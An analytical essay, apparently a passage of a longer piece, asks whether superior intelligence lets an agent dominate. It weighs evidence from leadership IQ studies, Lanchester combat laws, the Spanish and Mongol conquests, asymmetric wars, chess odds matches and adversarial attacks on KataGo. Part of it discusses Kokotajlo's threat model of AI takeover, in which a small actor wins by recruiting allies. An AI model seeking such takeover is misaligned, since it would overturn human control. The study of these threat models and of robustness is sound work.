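| Leader's IQ | Members up to 15 points below | Members above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 115 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

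A leader with an IQ of 145 has almost no rivals, but almost nobody understands the leader either.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the model on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Assuming that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, the model predicted that the best IQ for a manager would be about 124. Colleagues gave the highest leadership ratings to managers with an IQ of about 120, which is not significantly different from the prediction.

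These ratings measure how good a leader seems. According to Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders*, earlier research found that groups with more intelligent leaders perform better on objective measures. In Strenze's figures, a leader's intelligence similarly correlates more strongly with the group's productivity (0.33) than with ratings of the leader (0.17). According to The Psychologist, the best level of intelligence may also depend on the team, so 120 is not an ideal IQ for all leaders.

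The model assumes that intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say, because simple language would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone accepted a simplified message, more intelligence would never reduce a leader's influence. The effect of being far more intelligent than an audience therefore depends largely on whether the agent would also be better at making itself understood. Many brilliant people explain things poorly, but brilliance in a field such as physics takes different skills from explaining.

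### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and anyone else who won the office would have much the same powers. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this, because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

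Some readers of Patel's essay replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. They argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks also matter. People have to win authority before they can use it, and intelligence may help them win it.

The most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but this is weaker evidence against intelligence giving power than it seems. Suppose intelligence were a major cause of power and the two had a correlation of 0.5, which is high for research of this kind. The most powerful person in a million would be about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, and on average about half as far above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of roughly 136, which about one person in 115 exceeds. In a country of 300 million, more than two million people would be more intelligent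 than this person.

Patel's argument explains why the correlation between intelligence and power can stay low even when people compete hard. Employees, voters and soldiers obey whoever holds an office, usually without asking how intelligent that person is. A clever rival has to gain that obedience, because thinking alone cannot replace it.

### Do groups gain more than individuals?

Patel also argues that intelligence does more for a society than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel draws partly on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, which benefits everyone in them. This is partly why Patel expects automated firms, rather than a single brilliant machine, to outcompete everyone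 else.

Experiments on small groups give this idea little support. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do on intelligence tests, so the researchers calculated a collective intelligence score for each group. This score correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups tended to score higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

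In one test, people working alone or in groups designed a building under a set of constraints. Individuals' intelligence correlated at 0.33 with how well they did alone, while a group's average intelligence correlated at 0.18 with how well the group did. In samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Crede and Howardson (2017) argued in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* that there was not yet enough evidence that groups have a general intelligence of their own. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) disputed this in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups in their experiments. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies, by a team that included Woolley, again found that how people worked together mattered more than their individual skill. So it remains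 uncertain how much a group gains from having intelligent members.

The idea that intelligent people cooperate more has better support. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published experiments in which volunteers repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains in the short run by betraying the other. Suppose, for illustration, that two players who cooperate get 48 points each per round, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 50, and two players who betray each other get 25 each. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can then expect 192 points each, while a player who betrays at once, and whose partner retaliates in every later round, can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

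The researchers had separated people with higher and lower test scores into different groups. Cooperation began at similar levels in both kinds of group, but it rose to almost 100 percent among the higher scorers and declined among the lower scorers. When they later mixed the two, the lower scorers earned more than they had among themselves, and the higher scorers earned less. The higher scorers' intelligence thus benefited the people they played with, as Jones would predict. But it did not give them power over anyone, and laboratory games for small sums are very different from politics.

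The IQ data are very poor for comparisons between countries, which might otherwise offer larger-scale evidence. In the best-known list of national IQs, published in 2002, Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small, unrepresentative samples, and the figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children with developmental disabilities in Spain. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the available studies for sub-Saharan Africa and estimated an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's.

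Even with accurate scores, it would be hard to show that intelligence makes countries rich, because rich countries can afford the better schooling and nutrition that raise test scores. Scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual results, because good and bad luck cancel out across millions of people. National IQ could therefore predict national income very well even if intelligent people did not benefit their neighbours. Jones answers that income rises several times more per IQ point between countries than between individuals. That would be evidence of a benefit to others if intelligence caused the whole increase, but national IQ data cannot establish that it did.

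### Is the human range too narrow?

Defenders of the premise can object that people differ too little in intelligence for this evidence to matter. Height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it helps a great deal against a team of children. If all humans are close together on a scale that runs from mice to superintelligent machines, we should expect weak correlations among humans.

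Grace replies that human performance varies widely. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength used to calculate the expected score between two players. With a gap that large, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between amateurs and a program that moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from a chess forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

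This reply shows that similar brains can perform very differently, but not that people differ widely in general intelligence. Chess champions have usually practised for many years. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled studies of chess players and found correlations of only about 0.24 between chess skill and several kinds of cognitive ability. A champion can therefore be far better at chess than a beginner without being much more intelligent.

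The objection is also partly right, because even a weak effect can produce a large advantage if the gap in intelligence is big enough. With a correlation of 0.2, an advantage of two standard deviations in intelligence predicts an advantage of only 0.4 standard deviations in income. If the relation stayed linear, an advantage of 20 standard deviations would predict an advantage of four, enough to out-earn all but about one person in 30,000. But nobody knows whether it would. Within the human range, as income rises among top earners, ability levels off in Sweden but rises faster in Finland and Norway, and ratings of leaders decline above an IQ of about 120. IQ scores are also rankings of people, so a score 20 standard deviations above the mean has no clear meaning.

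Some people differ so much in intelligence that one can control much of the other's life. Adults with severe intellectual disabilities often have guardians who decide where they live and how to spend their money. This is closer to dominance than anything in the data on income or office. But guardians usually get their authority from a court, which can also take it away, and a stranger as intelligent as the guardian has no such power.

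## Conquest and war between unequal groups

Wars between peoples test differences in knowledge, technology and organization rather than in native intelligence. There is no evidence that the Spaniards who conquered Mexico were born more intelligent than the Aztecs, or the Mongols than the Chinese. Wars therefore cannot directly test whether the more intelligent agent wins, but they can show whether a side that knows more and plans better can beat a larger one. That is relevant because greater intelligence would help in a war mainly by improving knowledge and planning.

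### How much quality makes up for numbers

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how good fighters must be to beat a larger force. The answer depends on how many people can fight at once.

In hand-to-hand combat, each soldier in the front line faces roughly one opponent, while the rest of the larger army waits. Suppose 100 skilled soldiers meet 300 ordinary ones and kill three for each soldier they lose. By the time they have lost all 100, the other side has lost all 300, so the armies are evenly matched. This is Lanchester's linear law:

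strength = quality × number

A side outnumbered three to one needs three times the quality.

With guns, everyone can fire at once and at any target. Let each of the 100 soldiers hit g opponents a minute, and each of the 300 hit r. The smaller side then loses 300r soldiers a minute, which is 3r as a share of its 100. The larger side loses 100g a minute, or g/3 as a share of its 300. The armies are evenly matched if they shrink at the same rate, so that g/3 = 3r, or g = 9r. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and can also absorb more hits. This is the square law:

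strength = quality × number<sup>2</sup>

A side outnumbered three to one now needs nine times the quality, and one outnumbered ten to one needs a hundred times.

In an example from MacKay's *Lanchester combat models* (2005), planning lets a smaller force win a battle it would otherwise lose. The force has 100 soldiers, each three times as effective as one of its 200 opponents. Its strength is 3 × 100<sup>2</sup>, or 30,000, against 40,000, so it loses if it fights them all together. But if its commander can split the enemy and fight 100 at a time, each half has a strength of only 10,000, and the smaller force wins both fights with about 58 soldiers left. MacKay also points out that a few very effective fighters among a crowd of enemies may face the easier linear law, at least early in the battle, because the enemies cannot all fight at once.

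Both laws assume that the two forces mix completely and fight with constant effectiveness, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. Real battles seldom meet these conditions. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (Dupuy Institute, 2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests of the laws against records of land battles. None of them established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. One of the nine, Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), found that no basic version of the equations fitted either battle particularly well. In 1954, J. H. Engel reported a good fit for the battle of Iwo Jima, but he had daily figures only for the American side.

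MacKay is not surprised by the poor fit, since nobody keeps accurate records during constant slaughter, and battles with good records tend to be a series of small engagements. He cites an analysis of many battles in which a side's strength rose with roughly the 0.7 power of its numbers. At that rate, a side outnumbered three to one would need only about 2.2 times the quality to match its opponent. But the best-fitting power varies too much between battles to predict the result of any one of them.

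The laws are still useful for estimating how large an advantage a small force would need, but they don't show whether a better commander can supply it. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon, thought that even the most talented general in the Europe of his day would find it very hard to beat an army twice the size of his own. European armies had similar weapons and training, so an outnumbered general had little to rely on except skill.

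### A few hundred Spaniards in Mexico

In the Spanish conquests, small forces seem to have defeated much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. In 2020 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used both cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can take over a large part of the world. His third example was Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

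Kokotajlo argues against a simple model of conquest, which he describes in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that model, an AI system that started in one laboratory with little money would need to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would require almost godlike technology. The Spaniards had no such technology. Their guns took two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

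Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have taken Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He attributes the difference to experience rather than talent. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

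Historians object that the Spaniards won as part of a much larger force. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. For the Spaniards to match 80,000 warriors alone, each would have had to be 80 times as effective as an Aztec warrior under Lanchester's linear law, and 6,400 times as effective under his square law. With their allies, they may not have been outnumbered.

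The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them, and then supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a refuge and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. Spanish reports deliberately understated the native forces, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, whereas the Tlaxcalans claimed to have saved Cortés during the siege. The Tlaxcalans had reason to exaggerate because they wanted privileges from the Spanish crown, but given their numbers, they almost certainly did most of the fighting.

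Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 percent of Cortés' army was native and thinks this supports his argument. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A conqueror who gains allies this way never has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

But the Tlaxcalans were also using Cortés to destroy an old enemy. They were used to empires that collected tribute and otherwise let conquered states run their own affairs, so Carballo thinks they expected a different outcome. Spain did let Tlaxcala keep some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spaniards ended up ruling the country, even though the Tlaxcalans had brought far more soldiers. The Tlaxcalans probably misjudged their partners because they knew so little about Spain, and they could not have worked out the missing facts by reasoning, however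 clever they were.

### Disease, civil war and luck

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. It killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan that summer, and many of his soldiers. It also killed native allies of Cortés, but most Spaniards were immune because they had caught the disease as children. The epidemic therefore strengthened the Spaniards both against their enemies and within their own alliance.

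Disease cannot explain all three of Kokotajlo's cases. Afonso succeeded in a region that already had the same diseases as Europe, though he captured ports from the sea and did not conquer the large states inland. In Mexico, even a 90 percent fall in population, which took about a century, would have left far more Aztecs than Spaniards. But the survivors may be unable to fight as an army if their commanders have died and nobody brings in the harvest.

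Pizarro arrived in Peru just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his half-brother Huascar. In November 1532 Atahualpa came to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants and left his army outside. Pizarro's men ambushed them and took him prisoner. Atahualpa's generals kept obeying him, so for months the Spaniards controlled much of the empire through him. After executing him in 1533, they found allies among Huascar's supporters and among peoples the Incas had conquered. Inca resistance still lasted until 1572.

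The ambush is probably the best example of a plan making up for a lack of soldiers, because Pizarro never had to fight the main army. He may not have invented the plan, since Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage in much the same way. The plan also required a state in which everyone obeyed one man, and a ruler who agreed to the meeting.

The Spaniards were also lucky. Kokotajlo says they came close to destruction several times, and that perhaps a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Kokotajlo points out that the Aztecs and Incas had the only major empires in the Americas, so the failed expeditions had no comparable state to attack. This suggests that a few outsiders may find it easier to take over a large empire with many resentful subjects than a thinly settled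 country with no tribute system to inherit and no ruler to kidnap.

If we treat knowledge and planning as a stand-in for intelligence, these conquests support more than the weak reading of the premise that the more intelligent agent wins, because a small group gained control of millions of people with real but not enormous advantages. They do not support the strong reading, that a large enough lead overcomes any disadvantage. The Spaniards depended on native armies, an epidemic and divisions they had not caused, and ships kept bringing them reinforcements.

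### The Mongols in China

Song China lost to the Mongols, who had less advanced technology. In the thirteenth century, the Song dynasty ruled well over 50 million people in southern China. It had gunpowder weapons, printed books, paper money and ships that navigated by compass, and it chose many of its officials by written examination. The Mongols numbered perhaps a million and had only recently begun to write their language. The two went to war in 1235, and the Mongols destroyed the last Song fleet in 1279.

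The Mongols were better than the Song at moving and coordinating armies. Each rider had several horses, separate columns could converge on a target from hundreds of kilometres apart, and commanders rose largely through ability. A century earlier, the Song had lost northern China and with it most of their pasture for warhorses. Song officials also distrusted their generals, because a successful general had founded the dynasty by seizing the throne.

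Cavalry was of limited use among the rivers and walled cities of southern China, so the Mongols recruited infantry and sailors in northern China, which they already ruled. Liu Zheng, a general who had deserted the Song, helped them build a river fleet. The fortress of Xiangyang held out for about five years until engineers from the Middle East built catapults powerful enough to break its defences. Its commander, Lü Wenhuan, then changed sides and helped persuade other Song officers to surrender.

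The Mongol conquest of the Song is evidence against the idea that the side with more knowledge overall will win. The Song were ahead in most fields, but the Mongols were ahead in the fields that decided campaigns, and they could hire or capture people who knew the rest. A technological lead protects one side only until its rivals acquire the technology. By the end, the Mongols also commanded far more people than just their own, as the Spaniards did in Mexico.

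### How often weak states win

Individual conquests are memorable partly because they are unusual. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) counts all the wars its author could find since 1800 between a strong side and a much weaker one, and a 2005 book of the same title updates the figures. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's total, because powerful states have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if that half was still at least five times the weaker side's total. A war would therefore qualify if one side had a little over three times as many people and soldiers as the other.

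| Period | Number of wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% | 12% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79% | 21% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% | 35% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% | 51% |

The strong side won about 71 percent of the wars overall, so resources matter a great deal, but they have mattered less over time. The table slightly overstates the weak side's success, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong.

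Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome of a war between unequal sides depends on whether they use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy is meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually in open battle. An indirect strategy is meant to break the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare if the weak side uses it, or through what he calls barbarism, the systematic killing or mistreatment of civilians, if the strong side does. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, while the weak side won 63 percent of those in which they used different kinds.

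He attributes this to how long the wars last. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, and the others lasted 2.7. A powerful state expects to win quickly, and when it doesn't, its public or its rulers may decide that the war is not worth continuing. The weak side has nowhere to withdraw to, so it can often outlast an enemy it could not defeat in battle.

The political scientist Adrien Schu criticizes this theory in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013). The two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the wars and the same approach in 151. The percentages imply that the weak side won about 14 of the 22 and about 35 of the 151, so about seven in ten of its victories came without the opposite approaches that are supposed to favour it.

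Strategy also explains little of the rise in the weak side's share of victories over time. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from about 6 percent of the total in the early nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950. If the weak side's odds of winning under each combination of approaches had stayed constant, this shift would have raised its share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but the share rose by 39. Schu notes that even when both sides used the same approach, the weak side's share went from 7 percent to 32 percent. Arreguin-Toft discusses several other possible causes, including the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and the growing number of democracies among strong states.

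In Vietnam, the United States was about 50 times as strong as North Vietnam on Arreguín-Toft's measure. By his account, American forces adapted well and had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but they withdrew in 1973 because the American public had turned against the war. Schu takes this as evidence that willingness to keep fighting, rather than strategy, decided the outcome. North Vietnam's victory gave it control of South Vietnam but not of the United States. In many victories of the weak, the weaker side likewise escapes domination by a stronger state without coming to dominate it.

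### Is good strategy intelligence at work?

A defender of the premise could say that strategy comes from intelligence. Cortés found allies, Pizarro planned an ambush, the Mongols recruited engineers, and guerrillas avoided battles they would lose. On this view, the side with more soldiers or better technology lost each time because its opponents outthought its leaders.

This may be true in some cases, but the argument is circular if the only evidence of the winners' intelligence is that they won. If Atahualpa had brought his army into the square at Cajamarca, Pizarro's plan would now look suicidally stupid, even though he would have been just as intelligent.

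Arreguín-Toft partly avoids the problem by classifying strategies according to what armies did, such as whether they sought or avoided pitched battles. However, some of his rules depend on results. He counts a bombing campaign that kills civilians as barbarism if it continues after damage assessments have cast serious doubt on whether it works. He predicts that barbarism will fail against a conventional defence, so this rule tends to put failing campaigns in the category he expects to fail. In 29 wars where the strategies changed, he used the last combination, the one closest in time to the outcome.

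To avoid circularity, researchers would have to measure strategic skill before they know who won. They could check whether generals who did well in earlier battles, given the armies they had, later win against the odds. They could also test officers' reasoning, assign them to unequal sides in war games, and count how often the higher scorers win with the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft's data contain no such measure, so they show that some choices improve a weak side's chances, but not that more intelligent leaders are more likely to make those choices.

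Many leaders did not work out their strategy for themselves either. Arreguín-Toft thinks guerrilla warfare spread after the Second World War because rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's success in China. An army's training and equipment also limit its leader's choices, and guerrillas need somewhere to hide and a population willing to feed and inform them. A brilliant commander on an open plain, among people who wanted the invaders to win, might see that guerrilla warfare was the best strategy and still be unable to wage it.

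## When skill overcomes a disadvantage, and when it cannot

Chess is a much better test than war of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Chess players have ratings based on their earlier games, whereas nobody measured commanders' skill before their wars. The stronger player can also start without a knight, a rook or a queen, which is called giving odds. By removing more or fewer pieces, players can find the handicap that cancels a given difference in skill. The result concerns skill at chess, not intelligence in general, but few other contests let anyone vary skill and resources separately.

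### The price of a missing piece

Chess ratings use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 600-point lead raises it to 0.97. International masters usually have ratings of about 2,400 and grandmasters 2,500 or more, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882.

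The formula also works in reverse. Someone who scores E against an opponent has performed as if rated

D = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(E / (1 − E))

points above that opponent. Suppose a master rated 2,400 scores 50 percent against a program rated 3,400 that has given up a knight. The knight is then worth 1,000 points between those two players.

These figures are unreliable when the gap is very large. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a discussion Blass started, one participant calculates that a player 600 points weaker should score about 3 percent, but doubts that this would happen in practice.

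### An amateur with an extra queen

A blogger with a rating of about 1,100 wanted to know what handicap it would take to beat Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3,549. According to the formula, the blogger could expect to score one point in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. The table shows the results from titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* and what each handicap was worth according to the formula.

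| Stockfish played without | titotal's results | Value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | One win and one draw in about 50 games | about 1,850 points |
| Two bishops | Two wins in four games | about 2,450 points |
| A queen | Nine wins in ten games | about 2,830 points |

At knight odds, titotal lost every game.

The winning method was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, where a queen is worth 9 points and a bishop or knight 3, the side with the extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30 percent more. If all the bishops and knights are exchanged, it has 27 against 18, or 50 percent more, and the opponent has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helps less at first because it starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

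A handicap is also worth more between strong players, because they are better able to use an advantage in resources. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, but perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who soon lose the knight by accident.

The blog post was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humans fighting a superhuman machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur will lose. By that reasoning, Stockfish, even without its queen, should have beaten titotal, but it did not. titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome, which contradicts the claim that the more intelligent agent always wins.

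### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

If a knight is worth only 1,000 points to an international master, 1,850 points is a suspiciously high value for a rook to an amateur. Stockfish was probably playing far below its normal strength.

Stockfish looks for the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies perfectly. Without a queen, it is losing whatever it plays, and it isn't designed to prefer the move an amateur would find hardest to answer. titotal made the same point, and suggested that a human grandmaster might do better at rook odds by setting traps an amateur would miss. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the best programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving them odds.

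Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free program that learned chess by playing against itself, had the same weakness. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that its ordinary neural networks played worse the more pieces they gave up. When a bishop was missing, the networks seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still on the board.

### Programs trained to give odds

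Volunteers have since built versions of Leela for odds games, and anyone can play them on the website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes one of the strictest tests so far. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players competed in person at a chess club, which made cheating difficult. Prize money encouraged them to play seriously. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers that played up to 12 games at once.

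Leela gave up a rook in 31 of the games. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 out of 31, or 71 percent. By the formula, that is a lead of 155 rating points. Its opponents were rated 2,166 on average, so Leela without a rook played like someone rated 2,321, just above the level required for the FIDE Master title. Its true level may be higher, because most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and were probably stronger than their ratings.

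Leela kept the position complicated until the human players overlooked something or ran short of time. They rarely lost through one obvious blunder. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on how closely their moves match the best ones. No human player won with a score below 97 percent, and some lost with scores above 90.

In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Leela can give a rook to the best players in the world. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50 it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, mostly with 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, lost by 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, as Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports. At knight odds Nakamura had won one game, drawn two and lost 13. This was still much better than other top-50 players had managed, since they had scored 4 percent in 80 games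 without a single win, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*

### How much thinking time matters

Leela moves within seconds whatever the time limit, so a longer limit helps only the human. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem results with the blitz results and estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points at rook odds and about 500 in ordinary chess. Much of Leela's advantage therefore comes from speed. A grandmaster with a few minutes may not find the safe move in a complicated position, but often can with a quarter of an hour.

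The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz games prove nothing, because players make careless errors they would avoid with more time. Kaufman replies that a strong grandmaster playing blitz makes about as many mistakes as a player rated 2,200 with half an hour. He accepts that the odds programs would perform several hundred rating points worse in long games, but says it is hard to recruit titled players for those games and harder to detect cheating in them.

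*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public challenge in March 2026 in which the chess engine Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. After 300 games against strong players, Leela had scored over 86 percent, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2,700, won with a total score of 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. Kaufman then announced a similar challenge with two knights missing.

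His estimates and the match results give a rough idea of how strong a human must be to hold Leela to an even score:

| Leela plays without | Human's time | Rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2,600 |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2,400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2,000 |
| A rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | about 2,900 |
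| A queen, for the human's knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | about 2,600 |
| A queen | Blitz | nearly 2,400 |

With enough time, the best grandmasters should therefore still beat Leela at knight odds. A player rated 2,750 would expect to score about 70 percent. Blass was also confident in October 2025 that top players would win such a match. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won one in January 2025, with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), though Leela has improved since.

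In chess, these results strongly support the middle reading, that the more skilled side usually wins despite a moderate disadvantage. But people can badly misjudge which disadvantages are moderate. With an extra queen, an amateur rated 1,100 beat Stockfish nine times in ten, but a human has to be almost an international master to break even against Leela in blitz with the same advantage. Time limits explain part of the difference, and Leela's training explains the rest.

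### Learning from human mistakes

The first odds versions of Leela used ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes a program play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gave a Lichess rating of about 2,250 for the version that started without its queen against an opponent missing a knight. By March 2026 Kaufman put the rating at this handicap at about 2,800. The earlier rating was for slower games, which are harder for Leela, so the real improvement was somewhat smaller than 550 points.

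The developers then began to train networks specifically for odds games. One network plays a piece down against another that imitates human play, and the two never swap sides, so the first learns both how to play without the piece and which moves humans are likely to miss. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this takes 100,000 to 500,000 games if training starts from a network that is already strong, and would take millions from scratch.

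Results in odds games soon improved. The program Komodo had earlier won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 knight-odds games against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that one of the first specialized Leela networks won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move.

Leela also played worse at odds if it searched for too long. It chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and spends more of its search on replies that turn out to be good. With enough time, it finds the opponent's correct reply to each trap, rejects the trap, and plays a safer move that loses slowly.

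Joshi's solution treats the two players differently. After the program has examined a position where the opponent moves next a set number of times, it stops revising its estimate of how the opponent will reply. From then on it samples replies, including bad ones, in fixed proportions, while continuing to improve its own moves. Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

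| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins when assuming an imperfect opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 25 times as much calculation reduced the program's share of wins from 35 to 25 percent. More calculation helped consistently only when the program had a realistic model of its opponent. Joshi reports that adding such a model raised the program's rating by about 150 points in online games against humans.

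The odds programs improved because their developers gave them accurate information about the mistakes humans make, without needing to be better at ordinary chess. Anyone who had used titotal's experiment to estimate how large an advantage humans need against a machine would have guessed far too low.

### A blind spot in Go

Weak players can also learn which mistakes a strong program makes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo set to a superhuman level, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

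The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt, had the same weakness, as did a network with a completely different architecture.

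KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training, and by May 2023 a new version was beating the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games. The researchers trained new attackers in turn. *Beyond the Board* reports that one of them beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and in 27 percent when it searched 16 times as many. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) reports that another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 percent of games even with the larger search.

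Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. In the published version, they report that some of these stopped the known attacks, but none stopped attackers trained specifically against them. The defences have made attacks harder to find and less reliable, but have not removed the blind spot.

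These results show that a program can be much better than humans on average and still lose regularly to a bad player who knows its weakness. But the researchers needed a lot of ingenuity and computing to find the method, and they could practise for as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. An opponent that adapted would have been much harder to beat.

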